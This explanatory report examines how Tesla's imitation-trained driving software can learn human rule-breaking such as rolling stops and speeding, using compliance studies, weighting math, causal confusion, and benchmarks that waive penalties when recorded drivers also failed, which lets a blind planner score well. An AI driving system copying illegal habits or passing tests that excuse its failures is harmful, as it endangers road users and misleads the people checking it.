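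### Deleting a rule and retraining a network

Whether a bad habit was written or learned greatly affects how hard it is to remove. In 2022, Tesla's engineers could disable the function for rolling stops and read the code to check that nothing else called it. That function would then no longer run, though the rest of the code could still have had faults.

Engineers have no function to disable when a habit is learned. During the demonstration, the car detected a green light meant for another lane and tried to drive through a red light, so Musk had to take over. He explained that when version 12 makes a bad decision, Tesla gives the network more video of the situation, and said it would fix this error with more examples of proper driving.

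Retraining can also damage something that used to work. In *Tesla AI Day 2021*, Karpathy explained that Tesla had given its perception network a separate branch for each task, partly so that engineers could improve one branch without retesting all the others. Tesla gives up much of this protection when it trains a single network to do everything, because the parameters that affect how the car stops at a sign may also affect how it behaves at a traffic light. Electrek quotes Musk's passenger saying the version in the demonstration had "a slight regression with traffic lights". The passenger didn't say what had caused it, but engineers have to check for side effects like this every time they retrain.

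Tesla also has to show that the habit is gone. It can't do this by reading the network's parameters, so it has to test the car at many stop signs. To be 95 percent confident that the car rolls through fewer than 1 in 1,000, Tesla would need to record about 3,000 stops without a single roll. If the car rolled once, the required number would rise to about 4,700. The result would apply only to intersections like the ones in the test, and only until Tesla retrained the network.

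## How often do people break the rules, and how dangerous is it?

A network that imitates drivers will copy what they do at stop signs. Researchers have counted full stops since at least the 1960s. John Trinkaus watched the same four residential intersections for 17 years and saw full stops fall from about 37 percent to 1 percent, according to *Stop Sign Compliance*, a roundup by the Arizona cycling-law blog AZ Bike Law that quotes his 1997 paper.

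The 1 percent figure is not a reliable estimate of the national rate. All four sites were T-intersections, and their stop signs seem to have been meant mainly to slow traffic and discourage shortcuts. Drivers tend to ignore a stop sign when they see no reason for it.

### Other roadside counts

AZ Bike Law also collects results from Johannes Feest, S. J. McKelvie, A. R. Lebbon and colleagues, and local governments in Gwinnett County, Georgia, and Portland, Oregon. Other counts include NBC Connecticut's *Reckless on our Roads*, a television investigation that filmed five intersections, and a count by road safety volunteers in British Columbia that Fraser Valley News Network (2019) reported.

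| Count | Sample | Full stops |
|---|---|---|
| Feest, California, 1968 | Drivers with no cross traffic | About 15% |
| McKelvie, Canada, 1986 | Drivers with no conflicting traffic; a full stop had to last two seconds | 24.1% |
| Trinkaus, 1997 | Drivers at four residential T-intersections | 37%, falling to 1% |
| Gwinnett County, 1997 | Drivers at all-way stops | 7.4% |
| Portland, 2006–07 | Motorists | 22% |
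| Lebbon and colleagues, 2007 | Drivers with no conflicting traffic | 4.6% |
| NBC Connecticut | More than 2,300 vehicles at five intersections | About 24% |
| Fraser Valley News Network | 1,923 vehicles at six intersections | About 83% |

The Gwinnett County figure looks the most relevant because Tesla's feature worked only at all-way stops, but the figure may come from very few cars. The county sorted drivers into four groups, and all four percentages are consistent with a sample of 27 cars, two of which stopped.

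The Canadian volunteers recorded 321 drivers who rolled or didn't stop at all, which leaves 83 percent who presumably stopped. The columnist who reported the count suspected the volunteers of being "very generous" about what a proper stop was. He was probably right, since in every other count at most 37 percent of drivers stopped.

### What counts as a stop?

One source of disagreement is speed. A car moving at 1 mph can look stationary from the roadside, while a sensor in the car would show that it never stopped. One traffic engineering worksheet classifies cars moving at up to 3 mph as "practically stopped", which would include a Tesla rolling at the 2 mph that Musk described.

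Observers also have to decide where the car must stop. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, counts a complete stop beyond the line as partial compliance and any rolling stop as noncompliance. Drivers sometimes have a good reason to go past the line. *Driver stopping behavior at stop-controlled intersections with sightline limitations* explains that parked cars, plants or buildings often block the view from it. In the Minnesota study *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Stop Lines in Increasing the Safety*, Duhn, Dirks and colleagues suggest moving the stopping point in such places or reconsidering whether the intersection needs a stop sign.

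Traffic makes a large difference too. J. M. Mounce's 1981 study of 66 intersections, which is also in the AZ Bike Law roundup, found fewer violations where the main road was busy and more where drivers on the quieter roads had a clear view. McKelvie found that most drivers stopped when another vehicle was nearby and only slowed when the road seemed clear.

A network trained on such drivers could therefore learn to stop for other cars but only slow down for the sign itself. Tesla's engineers programmed much the same behavior into the 2020 feature.

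### Drivers in instrumented cars

Sensors avoid some of the problems of roadside counting. The Federal Highway Administration's *Evaluating the Relationship Between the Driver and the Roadway* (2024) used recordings from volunteers' own cars, which logged speed ten times a second. Researchers at Iowa State University analysed 3,959 trips by 276 drivers through 46 rural all-way stops.

The researchers called it a full stop if the car slowed to about zero, a rolling stop if it braked to less than about 5 mph, and no stop if it stayed above that speed. Drivers made no stop in 34 percent of the trips. The researchers pooled full and rolling stops in their all-way results, so those results don't give a rate for full stops alone. Some of the right turns may also have been from separate lanes where drivers only had to yield.

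The cars' lowest speed near the intersection averaged 4.1 mph, which is within the range at which Tesla's feature rolled. But the average speed limit was about 42 mph, so Tesla's software would have stopped completely at most of these intersections. A system that faithfully imitated these drivers would have been less cautious there than the feature Tesla recalled.

The odds that a driver slowed to below 5 mph were 7.6 times higher when another vehicle was at or near the intersection. Drivers also differed greatly. In the researchers' statistical model, a driver one standard deviation more prone to skipping stops than average had nearly eight times the average driver's odds of skipping one. Which drivers a company records may therefore matter about as much as the traffic they encounter.

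### Is Tesla's 0.5 percent plausible?

Elluswamy's figure of 0.5 percent, from the version 12 demonstration, is lower than any of the roadside counts. Kothari's account gives no sample, location or definition of a stop, so nobody outside Tesla can check the figure.

The figure is easier to believe if it means the share of drivers who stop completely at *every* stop sign, as one press account had it. Suppose a driver has a probability *p* of stopping fully at any one sign, and each stop is independent of the others. The chance of stopping fully at all of *n* signs is then:

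$$P = p^n$$

The share of drivers who stop fully at every sign can be tiny even when the share of full stops is much larger. At Connecticut's full-stop rate of 24 percent, only about 0.3 percent of drivers would stop fully at four signs in a row. At a rate of 59 percent, only about 0.5 percent would stop fully at ten in a row. These calculations treat each stop as independent, but real drivers are more consistent than that, and a few habitual stoppers would raise the share.

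If Tesla meant 0.5 percent of individual stops, it may have used a very strict definition, such as requiring the wheels to stop turning before the line, or looked only at empty intersections. Tesla also collects clips selectively, so its sample may not represent ordinary driving. The roadside evidence supports the claim that full stops are uncommon, but 0.5 percent shouldn't be taken as the rate for drivers in general.

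The exact rate matters most to a company looking for full stops as training examples. A million randomly chosen stop-sign clips would contain about 5,000 full stops at Tesla's rate and 240,000 at Connecticut's.

### Speeding and red lights

Drivers routinely break speed limits as well as stop-sign rules. Drivers exceeded the speed limit at some point in the last 600 metres before the intersection in 81 percent of the all-way-stop trips that the Federal Highway Administration studied in 2024, and exceeded it by more than 10 mph in 20 percent. These were rural roads, so the rates may not hold in cities.

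The Federal Highway Administration's *Motorist Compliance With Standard Traffic Control Devices* (1989) reported high violation rates for speed limits, stop signs, and right turns at red lights, where many drivers didn't stop first. In a survey from a 2018 paper that AZ Bike Law quotes, 99.97 percent of drivers gave answers that amounted to admitting they had broken some traffic law.

A system that imitates human drivers would pick up speeding as readily as rolling stops, and speeding can be far more dangerous. Suppose a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. At a speed limit of 30 mph, the car needs about 43 metres to stop. At 40 mph, it would still be moving at about 31 mph after 43 metres and would hit a pedestrian whom the slower car would just have missed.

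A car rolling at 5.6 mph has only about 3 percent of the kinetic energy it would have at 30 mph, so it is much less dangerous to a pedestrian in front of it. But it may roll into the path of a car on the cross street, and then the other car's speed largely determines how bad the crash is.

### Crashes at stop signs

Retting, Weinstein and Solomon (2004) estimated in *Analysis of motor-vehicle crashes at stop signs in four U.S. cities* that nearly 700,000 police-reported crashes happened at U.S. stop signs each year, about a third of them with injuries. That estimate is now more than 20 years old. In the four cities they studied, stop-sign violations accounted for about 70 percent of the crashes.

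Many of these drivers may have stopped first. A stop sign requires drivers to yield as well as stop, so someone who stops and then pulls out in front of another car has still violated it. According to a summary of research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, about two-thirds of crashes at stop signs involved drivers who said they had stopped first.

Other studies also point to misjudgment after the stop. The Federal Highway Administration's 2024 report cites research on right-angle crashes at rural stop signs in Minnesota. Of those crashes, 56 percent happened because a driver chose too small a gap in traffic, and drivers who failed to stop accounted for 25 percent. In Kansas, R. W. Stokes and colleagues concluded in 2000 that most drivers in such crashes either hadn't seen the oncoming vehicle or had misjudged its speed.

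The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that failing to stop accounted for a relatively small share of crashes but for more serious injuries. That may be because many of those drivers went through at full speed rather than rolling through at 5 mph.

### How much risk does a slow roll add?

Crash records are poor evidence here because they often don't distinguish a slow roll from a full stop. NCDOT, North Carolina's transportation department, counted a driver as having run a stop sign if police noted it or if the car was going 20 mph or more on impact. The speed test would usually miss a slow roll. Drivers who have just crashed also have a reason to tell the police that they stopped. Since most drivers don't normally stop fully, many of those who said they had stopped probably rolled. The Insurance Institute's study also left out four-way stops, where Tesla's feature would have operated.

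Recordings from inside cars are more informative, but crashes are rare. The Federal Highway Administration's 2024 study included 19 crashes, near-crashes and similar events in which the driver at fault had a stop sign. Researchers compared them with 111 uneventful trips:

| | Full stop | Rolling stop | No stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes and other events | 21% | 37% | 42% |
| Uneventful trips | 25% | 44% | 32% |

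Drivers who made no stop had 1.65 times the odds of a crash or near-crash, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.61 to 4.47. The data are therefore compatible with a large increase in risk or no increase.

Rolling stops were about 1.8 times as common as full stops in both the dangerous events and the uneventful trips, so this comparison shows no link between rolling and danger. But it includes only about 11 dangerous events, too few to rule out that a rolling stop doubles or even triples the risk.

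The Federal Highway Administration's 1989 study was much larger. Researchers watched drivers at more than 900 sites in four states for six kinds of violation, including incomplete stops. They found that violations were common but the resulting traffic conflicts, or near-misses, were "insignificant". In interviews, drivers said they often broke a rule when they saw "no risk" in doing so.

That finding is reassuring about drivers who judge the situation correctly, but a car that copied their rolling stops and judged the intersection less well might not be as safe.

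Looking early may help explain how drivers make rolling stops without crashing. The Federal Highway Administration's *Leveraging the Second Strategic Highway Research Program Naturalistic Driving Study* (2017) found that rolling drivers spent 74.5 percent of the time before their stop scanning the intersection, compared with 39.2 percent for drivers who stopped completely, who mostly drove up to the line, stopped and then looked. A Tesla's cameras cover several directions at once, including the road ahead and the cross street. But looking early doesn't help if a hedge or parked van blocks the view until the car reaches the line.

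All-way stops also prevent many crashes even though drivers often roll through them. NCDOT estimated that converting intersections to all-way stops cut crashes by 68 percent and injury crashes by 77 percent. NCDOT's *Evaluation of the Conversion from Two-Way Stop Sign Control to All-Way* describes earlier research by Lovell and Hauer, who found that total crashes fell by 40 to 62 percent. Much of the benefit may come from everyone slowing down and expecting to yield. Neither result shows how many more crashes full stops would prevent.

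### Illegal and dangerous driving

The law is an imperfect guide to danger. A slow roll through an empty intersection with a clear view is illegal but probably adds little risk. A driver can also stop lawfully while paying too little attention to what is coming. In the 2024 study, distracted drivers at stop signs had 3.56 times the odds of a crash or near-crash, although that result wasn't statistically significant either. The distractions included eating, adjusting the car's controls and dealing with a passenger, which are often legal.

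A network that copies drivers could therefore learn dangerous habits that a check for traffic violations would miss, such as taking gaps in traffic that are too small. A developer who removed every clip of illegal driving from the training data would still have to look for these habits.

Rolling stops may also do harm that doesn't show up in crash comparisons. Massey University's *Stop sign behaviour causes concern* describes a New Zealand study in which drivers tended to copy a car ahead that failed to stop, but were unaffected by one that did stop. A car that rolls through stop signs could therefore lead other drivers to do the same.

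## How does a model trained on human driving pick up bad habits?

Suppose a company has clips of 1,000 drivers passing the same stop sign with nobody else around. Five of them stop completely, and the other 995 roll through at 5 mph. Elluswamy gave this full-stop rate of 0.5 percent in 2023, but it is probably too low for drivers in general. The other numbers are illustrative.

The company trains a network to reproduce what these drivers did. Some stopped and others didn't, but the clips all show the same sign and the same empty road, so the network can't predict which drivers will stop. The car's behavior at the sign then depends on how the engineers have the network produce a single action from these conflicting examples.

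### Copying the average, the majority or the mix

The Wayve and Siemens teams penalised squared differences from the human driver. A network trained that way would look for the speed *s* that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$0.005\,(s-0)^2 + 0.995\,(s-5)^2$$

If 995 of 1,000 drivers roll through a stop sign at 5 mph and the other five stop, their average speed is 0.995 × 5 = 4.975 mph. A car that learns this average rolls through at that speed every time, only 0.025 mph slower than if none of the drivers had stopped.

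In other situations, averaging what drivers do can produce a dangerous path. If half of all drivers pass a fallen branch on the left and half on the right, the average path runs straight into the branch. Many developers therefore have the network estimate how likely a person would be to take each action on a list. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) used a list of 256 actions.

If the car then takes the most likely action, it never stops at this sign. If it picks an action at random according to the estimated probabilities, it stops about once in 200 passes. Random picking copies the drivers as a group most faithfully, but it makes the car hard for others at the intersection to predict.

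In each case, the network performs well on its training task. On these clips, a policy of always rolling at 5 mph has an average squared error of 0.125, while the lawful policy of always stopping has an error of 24.875, which is 199 times as large. Training therefore pushes the network away from stopping.

The example is simpler than real driving because all its clips look alike. When clips differ, for example because only some show other traffic nearby, a network can learn when people stop as well as how often.

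### The drivers in the data

Public research datasets contain rule-breaking too. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) found that drivers in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic, often broke the rules on speed limits and safe following distance.

In *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles*, Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak (2025) trained a planner to copy nearby cars as well as the recording car, treating the nearby drivers as additional experts. They kept a nearby car only if the sensors had tracked it throughout the scene, it had stayed within 50 metres and it was on the drivable part of the road. They then favoured cars that turned or changed lanes, but none of these criteria tested whether a driver obeyed traffic law.

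With a tenth of the original data, the planner did about as well on the usual measures as one trained on all of it, and it collided less often. It also had a hand-written check that scored its plans partly on traffic rules, so a bad habit would have affected its driving only if the plan passed that check. A planner without such a check would lack this protection against habits learned from nearby drivers.

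### Giving full stops more weight

Engineers can counteract a habit by making the rare good examples count more in training. Suppose each clip of a rolling stop counts once and each clip of a full stop counts *w* times. If full stops make up a share *p* of the clips, their share *q* of the total weight is:

$$q = \frac{wp}{wp + (1-p)}$$

Solving for *w* gives the weight that full stops need to reach a target share:

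$$w = \frac{q(1-p)}{(1-q)p}$$

When *p* is 0.005, full stops need a weight of 199 to make up half of the total and 99 times that, or 19,701, to make up 99 percent. If *p* were 0.24, the share of drivers whom reporters filmed stopping fully in Connecticut, the two weights would be about 3 and 314. A company therefore has to know how often its own recorded drivers stop, using a definition of stopping it is willing to defend.

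The same weight also has very different effects on different networks:

| How the network chooses | No extra weight | Weight of 199 | Weight of 19,701 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed | Rolls at 4.98 mph | Rolls at 2.5 mph | Rolls at 0.05 mph |
| Most likely action | Never stops | Exact tie | Always stops |
| Random pick | Stops 1 time in 200 | Stops half the time | Stops 99 times in 100 |

With a weight of 199, the averaging network looks more careful but still never stops. The network that takes the most likely action switches from never stopping to always stopping as the weight passes 199.

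Large weights also waste data. Statisticians describe the loss with an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would be about as informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 500 of 100,000 training clips show full stops, and each of those gets a weight of 199 while the rest get a weight of 1, the whole set is equivalent to about 1,990 equally weighted clips. Raising the weight to 19,701 reduces that to about 510, so the network is learning from little more than the 500 full stops. Any quirk of the drivers in those clips, such as waiting a long time, then has a large effect on how the car drives.

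The car may also learn to stop where it shouldn't. Suppose one driver in 1,000 stops at junctions without a stop sign, perhaps to let a passenger out. If engineers give every full stop a weight of 199 wherever it happens, the share of these stops in the weighted data for such junctions rises from 0.1 percent to about 17 percent. With a weight of 19,701, it rises to about 95 percent. Engineers can avoid this by weighting only the stops made at stop signs, but then they need accurate labels for the signs and a network that can distinguish junctions with stop signs from those without.

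Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues at Qualcomm (2026) tried a milder version on recorded driving in *RedLight-VLA*. Hard braking appeared in only about 1.5 percent of their video frames, so it contributed little to the average error. They weighted examples of braking and setting off again up to 15 times as heavily as normal, and also trained the network to output the state of traffic lights and the position of stop lines.

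With both changes, the network's planned path crossed the line at a red light in 6.8 percent of cases, down from 7.3 percent. But it wrongly planned to stop at green lights in 3.9 percent of cases, up from 3.2 percent. The weights do not fully explain that increase, because the figure was 4.0 percent when the team added only the reporting task. The team did not test rule-following with the weights alone, but the highest weight it used was less than a tenth of the 199 needed in the stop-sign example.

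Example weights can also lose their effect as training continues. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports that after enough training, standard networks behaved much like networks trained on unweighted examples, for most weight ratios up to 256 to 1. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a theoretical account of this effect in networks that can fit all their training examples. Roughly, once the error on an example reaches zero, multiplying it by a weight of 199 doesn't change it.

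The 2018 experiments tested classification rather than driving. A company with so much video that its network sees each clip only a few times may never reach that point. Penalizing large parameters in the network also restored some of the effect. But engineers can't assume that a weight of 199 will produce the behavior the formula predicts, so they still have to test the car.

### Why the recordings look safe

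A habit can be dangerous without leaving much trace in the recordings. Suppose that rolling instead of stopping adds one crash per million passes. That rate is invented, since the studies of instrumented cars are far too small to supply a real one. The expected number of extra crashes in 100,000 clips is then:

$$100{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.1$$

A dataset of that size would have about a 90 percent chance of containing no such crash. The company would need about 3 million clips for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

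Even if the training data included a crash after a rolling stop, behavioural cloning would still train the network to roll. The network is scored on how closely it matches the driver's actions, and what happens afterward doesn't affect the score. A sensible company would remove the clip, but the remaining clips would then show people rolling through stop signs without coming to harm.

The same risk adds up across a fleet. If each of Tesla's 1.7 million FSD customers had a car that rolled through one stop sign a day, the hypothetical rate would mean about 620 extra crashes a year.

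A company can also look for danger in near-misses and sudden braking, which are more common than crashes. Tesla's fleet is large enough to find many examples of both. But engineers have to search for these examples and decide what the network should learn from them, because imitation alone won't do either.

### What drivers know and the car doesn't

Some copied actions are dangerous because they were already risky when people did them. Copying can also make an action more dangerous, because human drivers respond to things that the car can't observe.

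A hedge at a corner might block the car's cameras, while drivers can see past it by leaning forward. If the cross street is clear in 90 of 100 passes, drivers roll through those 90 times and stop the other 10, when they see a car coming. The cameras record the same hedge every time, so the network learns only that people roll through this corner 90 percent of the time.

If the network picks its action at random in those proportions, it will roll out in front of an approaching car in about 9 of those 10 cases. If it always takes the most likely action, it will do so in all 10. The drivers it copied never rolled out in front of an approaching car. A car that can't see past the hedge should stop and creep forward every time, but no driver in the recordings did this because none of them needed to.

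Researchers use the term "imitation gap" for this difference in what the human and the car can observe. This gap can also make recorded behavior look senseless. *Nocturne* (2022), a benchmark built on recorded traffic, includes drivers who seem to stop in the middle of a highway for no reason. Often they were waiting behind other cars that the recording vehicle's sensors had missed.

Grislain and colleagues built IGDrivSim to measure the effect of the gap between what the demonstrator and the learner can see. They began with a small maze in which the demonstrator always knew where the goal was but the learner could see only nearby squares. The demonstrator went straight to the goal, so the learner never saw anyone search for it and did not learn to search. When both had the same view, even a limited one, imitation worked very well.

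The researchers then used Waymax, a simulator that replays nine-second scenes from the Waymo dataset. They trained networks on about 153,000 scenes and tested them on about 44,000. One network could use everything the sensors recorded. For the others, they restricted the view to a few metres, added errors to the car's position or hid other vehicles at random.

At each level of vision, they compared imitation alone with imitation plus a penalty for colliding or leaving the road. The networks learned from the penalty by reinforcement learning, while driving in the simulator. These are the percentages of scenes in which the car collided or left the road at least once:

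| What the car could observe | Collided: imitation alone | Collided: with penalty | Left road: imitation alone | Left road: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything recorded | 22.2 | 21.2 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Position errors, typically 3 m | 22.3 | 20.9 | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| Other vehicles hidden 70% of the time | 23.0 | 21.7 | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| 6 m in every direction | 23.5 | 22.7 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| 4 m in every direction | 24.3 | 24.3 | 7.2 | 4.3 |
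| 4 m in a 120-degree cone | 25.2 | 24.7 | 8.3 | 7.0 |

Grislain and colleagues concluded that imitation is less safe when human drivers can see more than the car can, and that a simple penalty helps. In scenes they inspected, the networks with the penalty braked hard when something came into view, whereas human drivers had anticipated it and slowed smoothly. A car with poor vision should brake hard in these situations, but human drivers rarely demonstrate this because they see well enough to slow down earlier.

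The maze is stronger evidence for the gap than the driving tests, where the penalty also helped the network that could observe everything recorded. Some of the benefit there may therefore have nothing to do with missing information. The researchers responded that even this network lacked information a driver has, such as the sound of traffic.

Limiting the view to 4 metres raised the collision rate of pure imitation by only about two percentage points. With a 6-metre view, the car left the road less often than with the full view. If the gap were the main cause of these failures, a much worse view should have increased them more. IGDrivSim also had no penalty for breaking traffic laws, so it doesn't show how the gap affects behavior at stop signs.

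The car's cameras also cover drivers' blind spots, so it could sometimes roll through a stop more safely than they did. But training a network only to copy drivers does not specifically teach it to use that advantage.

### Learning the wrong cause

A network may also learn a habit that none of its drivers had, through a mistake called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that can see the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking very well from the light. But when the network drives, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so it may never brake for a pedestrian.

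More information can make a network drive worse. De Haan and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in a realistic video game that compared a network given a record of the car's past path with one that wasn't. The network with the record was better at predicting human driving. But when driving in the game, it went about half as far as the other network and averaged 6.5 collisions to the other's 3.4, although the collision counts varied widely.

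At a stop sign, the misleading clue could be the car's own speed. A car standing still in one video frame is usually standing still in the next, so a network can predict well by assuming that stopped cars stay stopped. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calls this kind of failure the inertia problem. It is another possible explanation for the long waits that testers noticed in FSD version 12.1, but nobody outside Tesla can check.

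An imitation gap, where the driver can see something the network can't, may make this confusion more likely. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) explains the dashboard example by a hidden cause, the road hazard that made the driver brake and so turned on the light. If the cameras can't see that hazard, the light may be the best available predictor of braking.

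### Tests that treat the driver as correct

Testing can miss these habits because a test can rest on the same assumption that caused them. One common method shows the network a recorded scene and measures how far its planned path is from the one the driver took, so a lawful stop can count as a serious error. If the driver rolled through a stop sign at 5 mph, a car that stopped there for two seconds would end up at least 4.5 metres behind. In the Qualcomm study, the best network's path was on average only 0.9 metres off after three seconds in scenes with traffic lights or stop lines.

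A planner's distance from the human driver's path is a poor measure of its overall driving ability. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) found almost no correlation between this distance and the performance of 83 planners in a simulator where each planner's decisions affected what happened next.

Sudhakar and colleagues also considered distance a weak test, so they added measures of rule-following. But they counted planning a path across the line at a red light as an error only if the recorded driver had stayed behind the line. A network that copied a driver who ran the light was not penalized.

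Cao and colleagues made a similar choice more openly in NAVSIM v2, a public benchmark for driving software. It scores a planned path on collisions, staying on the road, driving in the right direction, traffic lights, progress and comfort, among other things. If the human driver failed one of these tests in the same scene, the benchmark waives the planner's penalty for failing it too. *CodeWAM* (2026), which still used the rule in November 2026, gives it as a formula. In simpler notation, it is:

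$$c = \begin{cases} a & \text{when } h > 0 \\ 1 & \text{when } h = 0 \end{cases}$$

Here *a* is the planner's score on a test and *h* is the human driver's (0 for a fail, 1 for a pass), and *c* is the score that counts.

The benchmark includes the waiver for two reasons. Labels are sometimes wrong, so a driver may appear to leave the road because of a map error. Drivers also sometimes break a rule sensibly, for example by briefly using the opposite lane to get around an obstacle. Without a waiver, the benchmark would penalise planners for handling such scenes properly.

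Those are good reasons, but the waiver applies whenever the driver failed, whether because of a bad habit or a sensible detour. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the waiver could hide important failures because human driving "is not always a gold standard for safety".

NAVSIM v2 has no stop-sign test, so a planner can roll through stop signs without a specific penalty. Adding a test would not help much, because the benchmark waives the penalty when the recorded human driver broke the same rule. If the recorded drivers stopped fully only 0.5 percent of the time, the benchmark would waive the penalty for rolling in 99.5 percent of stop-sign scenes.

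The waiver can also magnify technical errors. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, tested a planner that drove straight ahead and received no information about other road users. With one combination of software versions, it scored 79.6 on NAVSIM v2.2, higher than the 74.0 for a replay of the human driving.

A numerical fault had corrupted the simulated paths of both the planner and the human. As a result, the human failed several tests in almost every scene. The benchmark then waived the planner's failures, which inflated its score. When the researchers avoided the faulty calculation, the human scored 88.9 and the blind planner 13.3. On a smaller set of scenes, repairing the calculation alone put the blind planner last again, even with the waiver on, so the fault was the direct cause of the inflated score.

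*TrafficSignBench* (2026) tests planners against the traffic rules themselves, checking whether they obey particular signs and reach their destination in simulation. Standard planners did both in only 2.9 to 9.0 percent of cases, but some of the other cases may have been failures to reach the destination rather than broken rules. A planner trained specifically on the signs disobeyed them in only 198 of 5,800 runs but failed to reach its destination in another 1,430.

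## Can driving profiles and driver overrides teach a car to break the law?

Besides supplying recordings of their own driving, customers can pick a driving profile and override the car when they dislike what it does. A profile can make the car break the law immediately, without any training, and several of Tesla's profiles let the car drive above the speed limit. Overrides work more slowly, and they affect other people's cars only if Tesla uses them to train the network. The result then depends on how much weight Tesla gives to overrides by impatient drivers relative to those by frightened drivers.

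### From Mad Max to Assertive and back

Tesla first tested a setting called Mad Max, for pushing through heavy traffic, in 2018. Pushing into a small gap is risky but often legal. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* quotes Musk saying in 2019 that the more aggressive modes carried a "slight chance of a fender bender", a risk he thought drivers had to accept to get around Los Angeles. Jalopnik says Tesla withdrew the setting after a public outcry, but agrees with Musk that timid drivers get cut off repeatedly in dense traffic.

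The FSD profiles of October 2021 included illegal behavior. Drivers could choose Chill, Average or Assertive, and according to the on-screen description, a car in Assertive might perform rolling stops. After the recall, Tesla disabled rolling stops in every profile but kept the profiles. It renamed them Chill, Standard and Hurry in October 2024 with version 12.5.6, according to Tesla Oracle's *FSD 12.5.6*. It also added a "Max Speed Offset", which let drivers set how far above the speed limit the car could go.

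Mad Max returned on 16 October 2025 in version 14.1.2, as the fastest of five profiles. It "comes with higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than Hurry", according to the release notes quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla exec hints at FSD Mad Max mode's killer feature*. Elluswamy presented it as a mode for the most tedious driving conditions. A customer wrote, "If you are running late, this is the mode for you", and Tesla reposted the message.

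Within days, Jalopnik relayed reports of Teslas driving at least 15 mph over the limit and failing to stop at stop signs. Newspaper columnist Larry Magid wrote that Mad Max could reportedly reach 85 mph while weaving between lanes. These anecdotes don't show how often any of this happened.

A learned driving policy can detect a stop sign and still roll past it because the drivers in its training data did. Jalopnik's argument that FSD must be "deliberately choosing to break the law" because Tesla's cameras can read stop signs therefore doesn't hold for such a policy. The case for a deliberate choice is stronger for speed, since Tesla advertised higher speeds as the profile's purpose.

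### Who sets the speed?

Before version 14, a driver could set how far over the speed limit the car may go, such as 10 km/h, and the car would keep to it. Version 14 replaced that setting with the profiles. According to the release notes collected in Tessie's *Version 2026.15.7*, the scroll wheel on the steering wheel now changes the profile "rather than your precise max speed offset selection".

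Accounts differ on when drivers lost this control. SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding* dates the removal to July 2026, which is almost certainly wrong. Electrek's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' got me a speeding ticket* says version 14 removed it in October 2025. Magid was already complaining about the loss in *Tesla's FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed* when regulators began asking about the new Mad Max profile.

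In the summer of 2026, Tesla confirmed it would not bring back the control that let drivers set FSD's maximum speed. According to *特斯拉确认不会恢复 FSD 用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Elluswamy called a maximum speed setting an "anti pattern", a programmer's term for a common solution that causes more trouble than it solves. He said Tesla was working to make FSD fit each driver's preferences instead.

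Fred Lambert writes in the Electrek article that he was showing FSD to two friends in Quebec when the car reached 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone and a police officer stopped him. He had switched FSD on less than two minutes earlier in Standard, the middle profile, which he normally uses. He would have set the old control to allow 15 km/h over the limit, which would have kept the car at about 65 km/h.

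The difference in speed has a large effect on safety. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 50 km/h stops in about 45 metres. A car that starts at 78 km/h is still going about 69 km/h after 45 metres.

Lambert accepts that he was responsible, but he objects to having no way to tell the car how much speeding he will tolerate. He doesn't want a car that never speeds. One of his readers stays 5 mph over the limit because fines in his area rise steeply at 10 over, and no profile offers that choice.

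Other drivers want the car to go faster. A Teslarati tester found that Hurry in version 14.2.1 seemed to have a preset maximum of 10 mph over the limit. After the next update refined the profiles to the tester's satisfaction, Teslarati wrote that the earlier maximum "would routinely hold up traffic" on freeways. IT之家 reports that some owners find Standard too fast, while others have seen Mad Max drive below the limit. The same profile may therefore behave quite differently after an update.

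Removing the max speed control also didn't make the car more lawful, because the driving profiles can still exceed posted limits. The main change is that Tesla's software now decides by how much. *Tesla Just Confirmed Max Speed Control Is Not Coming Back to FSD*, a post by the Tesla accessories seller EVANNEX, suggests the removal helps Tesla in Europe, where Sweden and France have objected to software that can exceed those limits.

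### Why did Mad Max draw questions instead of a recall?

On 24 October 2025, eight days after Mad Max appeared, NHTSA said it was "in contact with the manufacturer to gather additional information" and that the human behind the wheel "is fully responsible" for driving the vehicle and obeying traffic laws (Shepardson, *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode*, Reuters). The agency had announced only that it was asking questions, though some headlines called this an investigation of Mad Max.

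NHTSA also began by asking questions in 2022. Tesla decided to recall the rolling-stop feature 11 days after it attracted wide publicity, but Mad Max was still available in July 2026, when Lambert listed the five profiles.

Neither the level of danger nor NHTSA's 2022 legal theory explains the difference. A car rolling through an apparently empty intersection at 5.6 mph probably puts people at less risk than one going well over the limit on a city street. In 2022, the agency treated an unsafe design choice as a defect even without a record of crashes, and the same reasoning could apply to a profile that speeds by design.

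One possible explanation comes from NHTSA's wider investigation of FSD's traffic violations, which began nine days before Mad Max appeared. In its opening document, NHTSA (2025) wrote that it would focus on whether FSD's actions "forestall the driver's supervision when they are unexpectedly performed". A sudden swerve into the oncoming lane leaves the driver little time to react, but someone who selects Mad Max expects to go fast, can see the speed on the screen and usually has time to slow down.

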